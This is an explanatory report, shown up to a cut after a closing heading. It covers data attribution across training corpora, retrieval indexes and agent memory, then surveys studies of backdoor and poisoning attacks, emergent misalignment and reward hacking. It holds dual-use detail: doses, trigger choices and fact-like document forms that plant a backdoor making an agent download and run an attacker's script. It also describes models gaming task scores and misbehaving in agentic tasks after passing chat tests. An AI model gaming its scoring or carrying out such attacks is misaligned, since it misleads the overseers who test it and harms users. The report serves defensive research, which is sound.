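# How training data, retrieval indexes and agent memory shape what AI systems do, and how to validate them

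## What are training data, retrieval indexes and agent memory, and how does each reach an output?

Training data, retrieval indexes and agent memory are the three bodies of data that shape what an AI system built on a language model writes and does. The training corpus is the text developers train the model on. A retrieval index is a searchable store of passages from which the system fetches text when it receives a question. An agent is a system that carries out tasks by calling tools such as search engines or payment systems, and its memory is text it saves during one task and reads in later ones. In this report, "data store" means any of the three. The same sentence can appear in all of them and lead to the same answer, but it reaches the answer differently from each, and this largely determines how hard it is to find out whether the sentence affected the answer.

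### The model and its training corpus

A language model is a program that computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from a stretch of text. It produces text by picking a token, adding it to the end and computing again. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set in training, and on the text the model has received, called the context. The context window is the maximum length of the context. The developer's instructions, the user's question, documents and earlier turns of the conversation all have to fit inside it. Weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the context changes.

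Training sets the weights in stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, using far fewer examples, to turn the text predictor into an assistant or agent. Anthropic describes its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) in these terms, and lists public web text, public and private datasets and text generated by other models among the training data. The stages differ greatly in size. For Olmo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of an intermediate "mid-training" and 45 billion of post-training, so post-training makes up under one per cent of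 the total. The stages also overlap. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers included instruction-following examples, the usual material of post-training, in the mid-training mix as well.

Training on a document slightly changes weights in the model that millions of other documents also change, so the model has no separate entry for that document that anyone could look up and delete.

### From a document to a passage in the context

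Retrieval supplies text to the model and leaves its weights unchanged, so an operator can update the information available to the system without retraining (Nowaczyk, *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, 2025). Before any question arrives, a developer splits the documents into passages, because both the search model and the language model accept only a limited length of text (*Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models*, 2025). A separate, smaller model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The index stores the passages and their embeddings.

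When a question comes in, the system embeds it in the same way and looks for the nearest passages. The usual measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding *q* and the passage's embedding *p*:

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system copies the few passages with the highest values into the context, next to the question, and the model generates its answer from that context.

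Retrieval settings vary widely. A standard pipeline in *IntrAgent* (2026), a work on finding information in scientific papers, uses passages of 500 tokens that overlap by 50, so that a statement on a boundary isn't lost, and passes the three closest to the query on to the model. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares passages of 80 to 140 tokens without overlap, discards very short ones and builds a separate index for each length, because each length produces a different set of passages. It also records whether the correct answer is still intact after the text is split. This check is useful because a rule and its exception can land in different passages, and the model may then receive only the rule. A passage that never ranks among the top few has no effect on the answer.

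### What an agent keeps for later

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes agent memory as a loop of two equations:

*a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, *R*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ), *g*ₜ)

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

At step *t* the agent receives an input *x*ₜ, say a customer's message. The function *R* fetches relevant entries from the memory *M*ₜ, and the model π chooses an action *a*ₜ based on those entries and the current goals *g*ₜ. The function *U* then updates the memory using the action, the feedback *o*ₜ and any score *r*ₜ. The update can add an entry or merge, summarise or delete older ones.

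Agent memory is often searched with the same software as a retrieval index. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by where their contents come from. An index traditionally holds documents that people maintain outside the system, whereas memory comes from the agent's own actions and their results. The paper acknowledges that this distinction has become less clear, since some indexes now update themselves during use.

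Du gives an example of agent memory that involves product returns. An agent handles hundreds of requests, records each one, and later condenses the records into a rule that customers who received damaged goods within seven days may have an express replacement. From then on, it loads the rule along with the details of the current case. Du calls this condensing step fragile and hard to validate.

To continue a long task in a fresh context window, a model writes a compaction summary of the task, and each round of summarising drops detail. Du imagines an agent with 50 interactions a day, whose first week has been through at least three rounds. An instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly is the sort of rare detail that disappears. The example is hypothetical, but the design of real systems makes it plausible. *Use and Disuse* (2026) instructs its summarising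 model to retell older events "one grain coarser" each time, and to carry forward anything already extracted as knowledge without judging it again. A later statement may still revise that knowledge, but if none does, a false rule can outlast the record of the conversation that produced it.

### The system as one function

With the three routes in place, the whole system fits in a single line:

*y* = *f*(*W*(*C*), *P*(*I*, *x*), *E*(*M*, *x*), *x*)

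An AI system's output depends on the request, the model weights fitted to the training data, the passages fetched from the retrieval index, and the entries fetched from agent memory. The training data affects every output, since the weights also govern how the model uses retrieved passages. The index and memory affect an output only through what the search fetches for that request. Unlike an ordinary index, memory is partly a product of earlier outputs.

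Suppose a shop refunds goods for 30 days after delivery and has a customer-service assistant that can issue refunds. A customer asks for a refund on day 60. The assistant should refuse, but its training data, retrieval index or memory contains a false rule that allows refunds for 90 days.

If the rule is in the training corpus, it came from sources such as old forum posts and copied web pages, and it has no effect until a developer trains a model on them. Anthropic (2026) says it collected training data for Claude Opus 5 from March 2024 to July 2026, and that its crawlers may encounter most forms of publicly available online data. A page collected at the start of that period could not have affected the finished model until more than two years later. If the rule is in the retrieval index, it might come from an outdated help page, and it can affect the answer to the next question. If it is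 in memory, the agent might have saved an exception as a general rule, for example after a supervisor allowed one late refund because the courier had lost the parcel.

| | Training corpus | Retrieval index | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | After the next training run | With the first question after the index updates | In the next task that fetches the entry |
| Who could have written it | Anyone whose pages or datasets the developer collects | Anyone who can edit an indexed document | The agent, on the basis of customers' messages, tool results or its own actions |
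| Whom it reaches | Potentially the users of every product built on the model | Customers whose questions fetch the passage | One customer or all of them, depending on who shares the memory |
| What removal costs | A new training run, or an approximate correction to the weights | Deleting the passage and its copies | Deleting the entry and everything the agent derived from it |

The bottom right-hand cell leaves out the most work. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps. Once the assistant has paid a refund on day 60 and saved the case as a precedent, deleting the original rule neither removes the precedent nor recovers the money.

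### The counterfactual effect

An item in a data store matters if the output would have differed without it. The counterfactual effect is the size of that difference. For a store *S* and an item *i* in it,

Δ(*i*) = *Y*(*S*) − *Y*(*S* without *i*),

where *Y* is some countable feature of the output and everything else stays fixed. Models usually pick tokens with a degree of randomness, so a single reply is a poor measure. A better one is the share of replies that grant the refund on day 60. If 90 in 100 do so with the false passage in the index and 5 in 100 without it, the effect of the passage is 0.85.

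The effect of a retrieved passage is easy to measure by removing it and asking the question again. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) did this with Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, on 200 questions that require facts from more than one article. The model answered 58.5% of the questions correctly with all five retrieved passages in the context. Removing one chosen passage lowered accuracy to 28.5%, while adding a second copy of that passage left it at 58.5%. Removing an average passage would cause a smaller drop, because *CUE-R* favored removing passages that the model had cited as evidence.

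The direct way to measure a training document's effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. For a model the size of Olmo 3 7B, this means training on about six trillion tokens for each document tested. Training is also partly random, so a single pair of runs may differ for reasons unrelated to the document. These problems motivate data attribution, which estimates such effects without retraining.

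Testing the effect of a memory entry is easier than testing that of a training example, but can be harder than testing that of a retrieved passage. The tester restores a snapshot of the memory from before the task, removes the entry and replays the task. For a single reply, this takes no more work than testing a passage. In a longer task, if removing the entry changes the agent's first action, the tool results and notes that follow also change. The tester therefore has to simulate the customer and the payment system, and rerun the whole task for each test.

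### Where removing one item at a time misleads

Suppose two passages in the shop's index, a help page and a list of common questions, both contain the 90-day rule. If either one is removed, the assistant still grants the refund because it can use the other. An auditor who removes one passage at a time will therefore measure zero effect for each and conclude that neither caused the refund.

Now suppose instead that one passage puts all members of the loyalty scheme on "extended returns", and another defines extended returns as 90 days. The customer is a member. Only the two passages together produce the refund:

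| Left in the index | The same rule twice | Two halves of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both passages | Refund | Refund |
| Only the first | Refund | No refund |
| Only the second | Refund | No refund |
| Neither | No refund | No refund |

When a refund depends on two passages together, removing either one stops it, so each has an effect of 1 and the effects add up to 2 for a single refund. An auditor who finds one passage may conclude that it was the whole cause and delete only that one, leaving the other to take effect again as soon as a new matching passage is added. Screening passages one at a time also misses both, because neither changes the output when added alone to a clean index.

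Philosophers and computer scientists know this pair of cases from a forest fire. Halpern and Pearl (2000), in *Causes and Explanations*, have two arsonists drop lit matches, where either match is enough to burn the forest down or where it takes both. Their way out is to test one match under a supposition about the other, namely that it was never lit. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, carried the idea over to databases. An item is a counterfactual cause of an answer if removing it alone removes the answer. It is an actual cause if there is some set of other items, the contingency set, whose removal leaves the answer standing but makes the item decisive. Its responsibility is

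ρ = 1 / (1 + size of the smallest contingency set).

Each duplicate of the refund rule thus has a responsibility of 1/2, and each half of the split rule has a responsibility of 1. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) instead counts the two duplicates as one joint cause and neither as a cause by itself. This difference matters little to someone cleaning an index, who has to remove both copies either way. The practical problem is the number of tests, since twenty passages make 190 pairs and more than a million subsets.

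Redundancy is common enough to spoil real measurements. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested four models on long documents in which a needed fact appeared more than once. When they covered only the location that the benchmark lists as the source, 76–94% of the models' correct answers stayed correct, compared with 20–53% when they covered every known location. The test used only 25 to 32 answers per model, from documents picked because they contained a copy, though about a fifth of the questions in a broader sample also had one. They add that neither test can identify which copy the model used. Jain and Vedam removed two supporting passages, separately and together, for 51 questions. For 13.7% of the questions, removing either passage alone did no harm but removing both did. They call this pattern "complementary", but it is the pattern expected when two passages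 duplicate each other.

Training data behave in the same way. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) duplicates every example in a small dataset, after which removing any single example has no effect. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves the same for an idealised dataset in which every example has an equivalent. Testing the effect of removing one example at a time would therefore make a false rule that many websites have copied look harmless.

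There is less evidence on items that affect an output only in combination. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses questions built on two to four facts and finds that searches returning up to 25 passages fetch all the facts for fewer than half of the questions. Models in the same work often answered correctly while citing only one of two required facts, so it is doubtful that every fact is necessary or that one missing passage always prevents a correct answer.

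Duplicates can also sit in different stores. If the weights and a passage both supply the figure of 90 days, deleting the passage may not change the answer, even if the model had relied on it. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) therefore replaces a value instead of deleting it. In the shop's case, a tester would change 90 to 75 in every passage, keep the rule out of memory and ask again. A reply of 75 would suggest that the model used the passages, and a reply of 90 that it used the weights. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that Abbas and colleagues could test came from the weights. The share depends on the false value chosen, and for one model it rose from 4.6% to 16.3% as they moved the substituted date further from the original.

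## How few documents in a training corpus are enough to change a model?

A wrong answer that comes from a model's weights traces back to something in the training corpus. Nobody can read a corpus of trillions of tokens, so it matters how little planted text is enough to change the model. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on poisoning, which means placing content in a data store to change a system's behaviour. The usual experiment plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Backdoors are convenient to study because researchers know which documents they planted and can compare the model's output with and without the trigger.

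### Two hundred and fifty documents

Earlier experiments set the amount of poisoned data as a share of the corpus, for example 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether that amount has to grow with the corpus. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per weight, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. This ratio is known as "Chinchilla-optimal" after research on how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount, so the smallest corpus had 6 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and every configuration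 ran three times with different random seeds.

The poisoned documents taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens is

PPL = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁) ).

A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random text. The models continued 300 clean excerpts, once with the trigger appended and once without. If perplexity was more than 50 higher with the trigger, the text had visibly degraded.

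The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every size. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. That is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The number of documents needed is only roughly constant across model sizes. Anthropic's published plots show that, at 250 documents, the 600M model changed later and less than the larger models. Its perplexity ended about 240 higher, while theirs ended roughly 400 to 500 higher. At 500 documents, the four models' curves overlap for most of training.

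### Why a count differs from a share

If an attack needs a fixed share *s* of a corpus of *N* tokens, the attacker has to write *sN* tokens, so the work grows with the corpus. If it needs a fixed number of tokens *k*, the required share is *k*/*N*, which shrinks as the corpus grows. If the required share were 0.1%, an attack on the 260-billion-token corpus would take about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, and an attack on the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3 7B would take about 3.5 million. A person with a few websites could write 250 pages, but hardly 3.5 million. A larger corpus also draws on more sites, which gives an attacker more places to put the pages.

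One plausible reason that clean text dilutes the poison so little is that clean documents never contain the trigger. Training on them changes the weights but doesn't teach the model what should follow the trigger. Another possibility is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the larger amount of clean text they receive. The runs on half and double the standard amount of training data help to separate these explanations, because they differ fourfold in corpus size but use models of the same size. The models still began producing gibberish after a similar number of poisoned documents, which suggests that dilution itself is weak, at least within this range.

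A second set of experiments supports this for a different behaviour. The researchers resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from the halfway point, using an intermediate version its developers had released. The trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. The attack success rate, here the share of triggered outputs that changed language, depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, even though the poisoned share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%.

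How the samples were spread out had a smaller effect. Models needed more of them when many fell into the same batch, the group of texts a model processes before each update of its weights. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison. Clean training afterwards slowly weakened the backdoor, so clean text does have some effect. (It does not always help, since some clean data can strengthen a poison.)

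The figure of 250 comes from the gibberish experiment and should not be used as a general threshold. In one Pythia test that used batches made up entirely of poisoned samples, a high success rate required about four batches of 1,024, or roughly 4,100 poisoned samples. Such batches use poison inefficiently, but the result gives some idea of how much the required number can vary.

### From gibberish to commands

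Gibberish is easy to produce and to measure before post-training, but an attack on a working agent has to produce an exact action and survive everything the developer later does to the model. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic safety training, and they report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not persist through the post-training they tried.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, using the open Qwen3 design and 100 billion tokens of web text for each. In the main runs, 0.1% of the text was poison. The same clean post-training then turned every model into a command-line agent, which answers requests with commands that run on the user's computer. This post-training used worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement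 learning on 200 command-line tasks with checkable results. The poison was designed to make the agent issue a command that fetches a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script later, so one memorised command allows many different attacks.

The experiment compared two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was a string of unusual punctuation, which an attacker has to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a target company's name. The company's employees would type such paths at work, so the attacker would not have to do anything after poisoning the corpus. The ordinary trigger also worked with new paths. After the first stage of post-training, the attack's success rate on the 4B model was 92.0% for new paths and 92.2% for paths from the poisoned documents.

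The poisoned documents also came in two kinds. Demonstrations were mock conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Statements were ordinary-looking texts, such as changelogs and forum answers, that mentioned the link between trigger and command as a fact. Statements worked far better. In the finished 4B agent, they succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare trigger, statements succeeded on 10.5% of prompts and demonstrations on 0.0%.

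Hu and colleagues suggest that later chat training overwrites a learned pattern of reply but not a supposed fact, because nothing in the clean data contradicts the fact. They did not test this explanation directly. The comparison also put demonstrations at a disadvantage, because they used many chat formats but never the finished agent's format. This is realistic for an outside attacker, who would not know that format. A defender searching for suspicious conversations would miss the supposed facts, which were the more effective poison.

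### One hit in 32 tries

The percentages above count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 replies contains the command. The argument for this measure is that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one hit. Someone who makes a single request is better served by the single-try rate, the share of all replies that contain the command. The results for statements, after all post-training and averaged over three training runs, were:

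| Model | Ordinary trigger, at least one hit in 32 | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least one hit in 32 | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of about 92% thus corresponds to roughly an even chance per request, and this for the largest model with the more effective trigger. One measure cannot be worked out from the other. If every reply had the same chance *p* of containing the command, the chance of at least one hit in 32 would be

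1 − (1 − *p*)³².

In one 4B run with the rare trigger, *p* was 3.96%, so the formula predicts at least one hit on about 73% of prompts. The measured figure was 20.0%. On those prompts, about one reply in five contained the command, while the other prompts produced no hits. An auditor who tried a handful of prompts many times could easily miss the backdoor, and would do better to try many different prompts.

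Individual runs also varied widely around the averages. For the 1.7B model with the ordinary trigger, three runs with the same design, corpus size and dose ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% by the 32-try count, so a single run is weak evidence of how dangerous a given dose is.

### What the controls and benchmarks showed

Hu and colleagues also trained one model of each size without any poison, so the poison's effect can be measured directly. The clean models never produced the command, with or without the trigger. For the 4B model and the ordinary trigger, the poison therefore raised the probability of the command in a single reply from 0 to 0.509. This is the combined effect of roughly half a million short documents, and the comparison can't measure how much any one of them contributed. Pretraining the 4B model took 4.5 days on 16 high-end graphics processors, which a laboratory could afford to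 repeat for one suspicious set of documents.

The opposite control tested poisoned models on prompts without the trigger. After post-training, they never produced the command on a standard set of command-line requests. On the rare-trigger prompts with the trigger removed, they produced it in at most 0.06% of replies.

Capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on five common benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. After post-training, the models poisoned with statements produced the correct first word of a command in 67.2% of cases and the exact command in 11.5%, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean model. Souly and colleagues found the same with Pythia, whose scores on eight benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point. Benchmarks measure average performance on inputs without the trigger, so there is no reason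 to expect them to detect a backdoor.

### Do the two studies conflict?

At first sight they disagree twice. In one, the same number of documents had a similar effect at every model size, while in the other success rose steeply with size. And 250 documents were enough in the first but had no measurable effect in the second. The designs explain much of this:

| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
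|---|---|---|
| Corpus as models grow | Grows in the standard runs, 20 tokens per weight | Fixed at 100 billion tokens in the main runs |
| Planted behaviour | Gibberish | An exact command |
| Time of measurement | End of pretraining | After clean post-training |
| Smallest dose with an effect | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | 2,500 documents, 500,000 tokens |
| Effect at that dose | Perplexity up by more than 200 | At least one hit in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts; 0.07% of single tries |

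The main runs of Hu and colleagues used the same count and share of poison for all three models, so they can't separate the effect of count from that of share. They suggest, though, that a larger model retains more of the same poison. This fits the gibberish result, where the smallest model was also the least affected at 250 documents. Gibberish may also be so easy to learn that most models reach a high level, which would hide differences between them. However, size was not the only thing that changed. With the corpus fixed, the 0.6B model trained on 167 tokens per weight and the 4B model on only 25.

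The smallest doses in the two studies are similar when measured in tokens. One is 0.00016% of 260 billion tokens, or about 416,000 (420,000 before rounding), and the other is 0.0005% of 100 billion, or 500,000. The number of documents differs by a factor of ten, because those in the agent experiments averaged about 200 tokens. Neither study tested the same amount of poisoned text in a few long documents and in many short ones, so it is unclear whether the number of tokens or the number of documents matters. Anthropic points out that an attacker who can get one page into the corpus could make that page longer. But if the model needs several separate updates, one very long page may have less effect than the same text spread over many pages.

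Similar doses had different effects. The 1.4% is 14 out of 1,000 prompts, and the 0.07% is about 22 out of 32,000 replies, from a single training run. A dose twenty times larger, 50,000 documents, affected slightly fewer prompts (0.8%), a difference Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. Because clean models never produce the command, these few replies show that some of the poison survived, but they are a weak basis for naming a minimum dose.

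Another set of runs is closest in design to the gibberish study because each model's corpus was proportional to its size. The five runs with 250 documents tested both triggers on the 0.6B and 1.7B models and only the ordinary trigger on the 4B model, and the 32-try success rate was 0.0% in all of them. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the rate was 0.6% for the 0.6B model, 20.8% for the 1.7B model and, as already mentioned, 0.8% for the 4B model. These three rates should be similar if the number of documents alone decided the outcome, but should fall steadily with model size if their share of the corpus did, because the same documents made up 0.07%, 0.025% and 0.01% of the three corpora. The results fit neither pattern, and one run per model is too few to settle the question.

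The results are therefore compatible. There is good evidence that a near-constant number of documents is enough to plant simple behaviours, when these are measured during or just after the training that plants them. For an exact action that has to survive post-training, the evidence shows that 250 short documents are too few, but not how the amount needed changes with the size of the corpus.

### False facts without a trigger

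The shop's false refund rule differs from these backdoors because it needs no secret trigger and the corpus probably also contains pages with the correct rule. Medical misinformation is a closer comparison. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber and colleagues trained a model on data that was 0.001% medical misinformation. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts (prompts written to draw out bad answers) increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The attack was cheap and technically simple.

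On a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% would be a million tokens, about twice the smallest amounts of poisoned text in the backdoor experiments. The effect was modest, but it did not depend on anyone typing a special string. In the same study, checking the model's answers against a graph of established biomedical facts caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the flagged answers were harmful.

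The number of documents needed to plant a false fact may not stay constant as the corpus grows. Unlike a backdoor trigger that appears nowhere else, a false claim about a vaccine or a refund competes with every correct page on the subject, and doubling the clean corpus would normally double the number of those pages. The effect may therefore depend on the share of pages on the topic that are false, which would make rare topics easier to poison than common ones. The backdoor experiments do not test this.

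### Poison in the post-training data

The agent experiments assumed clean post-training data, on the grounds that developers usually curate it privately. But many developers start from datasets and models that others have published. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security article on coding agents, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to an attacker's code running on a user's machine. The article covers the supply chain after pretraining, where a developer may take in a backdoor along with a useful dataset or model.

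The best evidence on how many poisoned examples it takes to change a model during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, comes from experiments by Souly and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined the attack success rate, measured here as the share of triggered harmful requests that the model complied with. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and its general abilities hardly changed. Tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, showed the same pattern.

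Poison added after pretraining goes through fewer later training steps that could weaken it, and it can take the form of the conversations the finished assistant will have. It is harder for an outsider to place, because they need access to a contractor, a published dataset or a checkpoint, while anyone can put up a web page that may end up in pretraining data.

### What small models can show about frontier models

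The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights, and the largest that was turned into an agent had 4 billion. Frontier models, the most capable ones from the leading laboratories, are orders of magnitude larger, so these experiments cannot establish how many documents would compromise one. They can prove that something is possible. For example, one working agent with a backdoor refutes the belief that clean post-training always removes what pretraining put in. They can also show which factors matter within the range tested, such as the form of the document.

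Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success kept rising with model size up to 4B parameters. This is consistent with an earlier finding by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), described by Souly and colleagues, that backdoors in Anthropic's models survived later training more often in larger models. However, Hubinger and colleagues had planted these backdoors after pretraining.

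These results may not extrapolate simply to production models, because developers can train those on far more text per weight. Olmo 3 7B received about 850 tokens per weight in pretraining, over twenty times the highest ratio in the gibberish experiments. In the agent experiments, the model with the most text per weight was the least affected. This could be because it was small, in which case a frontier model should be easier to poison, or because the amount of clean text per weight protected it, in which case heavy training may offer some defence. The runs on half and double the standard corpus favour the explanation based on size, but they went no higher than 40 tokens per weight.

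The agents also had little post-training, with about 150,000 worked examples and 200 reinforcement learning tasks, compared with 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3 7B. Reinforcement learning lowered the 4B model's success rate with the rare trigger from 13.8% to 10.5% by the 32-try count, and left the rate with the ordinary trigger roughly unchanged. A much longer run might or might not remove more of the planted behavior. The experiments also had no mid-training stage, in which developers give the model a higher proportion of selected, high-quality text. The planted action was always a fixed string, so the results do not extend to a coding agent that writes a different subtle flaw into each program.

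Anthropic argues that an attacker's main obstacle has always been getting documents into the training set, more than the exact number required. But an attacker may still be able to poison even 0.1% of a corpus. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. If 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus were poisoned, a filter that caught 99% of the poisoned documents would still miss about 5,000, twice the smallest number that had any effect on the 4B agent.

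## How can training data teach a model traits that no document states?

In most of the poisoning experiments so far, the planted text contained the planted behaviour, so a reader who opened the right document would have found the gibberish, the command or the false medical claim. Researchers have also found that models can acquire traits that none of their training examples express. Training on insecure code made a model give violent advice, lists of numbers made one name owls as its favourite animal, and stories about fictional AIs changed what a model chose when asked to act as an AI. Most recently, researchers found that harmless data can switch such a trait on.

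### Insecure code and broad misalignment

Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what a system's developers and users want, such as deceiving people or encouraging harm. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, with no comment pointing it out. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in over 80% of new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, up from 0% before fine-tuning. Some answers said that AIs should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no change. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

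The questions were open-ended, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm and for coherence. The coherence score was meant to keep garbled text from being counted as misaligned.

Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The most informative control kept the same insecure answers but had the user ask for insecure code, for example for teaching. This didn't produce broad misalignment either, so the flawed code cannot be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the intent behind the answers, which is probably malicious when someone slips security holes into a stranger's program but not when someone supplies them for a class.

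Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Betley and colleagues review, found evidence for this explanation. They identified a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity inside the network. Training on insecure code strengthens this pattern, which then also appears when the model answers questions unrelated to code. The pretraining corpus presumably taught the model how malicious people write, and the fine-tuning made it write that way more often. The effect also occurs in models fresh from pretraining, so it does not depend on post-training. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, it appeared only when at least 75% of the fine-tuning examples were insecure code.

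Malice may not be the full explanation. *Position* (2026) reports misalignment in models fine-tuned on harmless but odd preferences: 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) were misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic tastes, and 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after training on scatological tastes. Another group had measured 4.01% after training on openly misaligned code. Any unusual training data may therefore cause a little misalignment, although these rates are far below the 20% for GPT-4o.

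The format of the data also matters. In a test reported in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), researchers rewrote the prompts of three datasets, for instance as requests for advice, without changing the content, and this considerably changed the strength of the effect. Betley and colleagues also got more misaligned answers when they asked for replies in the form of Python code, which resembles the training data.

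Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, by training it alternately on risky and sound financial advice. At first, 40 sound examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Researchers have replicated the basic effect, but its size and how easily it can be reversed depend on superficial properties of the data.

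This effect also occurs outside artificial datasets. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found it in 2025 in models that had learned, under realistic conditions, to reward hack, or game a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Standard alignment training made these models behave well in chat, but they still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the problem.

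### Inoculation prompting

The control in which users asked for insecure code suggests a remedy, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) call inoculation prompting. During training, the developer explicitly requests the unwanted behaviour in the prompt, for example by telling the model to hard-code a solution so that the tests pass, then leaves this instruction out when the model is deployed. In four fine-tuning settings, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour and largely preserved the skills the data was meant to teach.

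The behaviour may still appear when the model is given the inoculation prompt again. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice. Without inoculation, 54.0% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. When every training example carried a prompt calling the model a malicious assistant, the rate fell to 11.3% in tests without the prompt but was 53.4% in tests with it, so the prompt had become a trigger for misalignment. With a higher learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each step), inoculation made no clear difference.

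For datasets that mix safe examples with ones that show an unwanted trait, Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* proposes adding the inoculation prompt only to the latter. Less of the trait then leaks into ordinary use, even if distinct safe examples make up as little as 1% of the data and the developer repeats them. The developer has to sort the examples reliably, because the leakage grows quickly when unsafe examples are labeled safe.

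### Traits in lists of numbers

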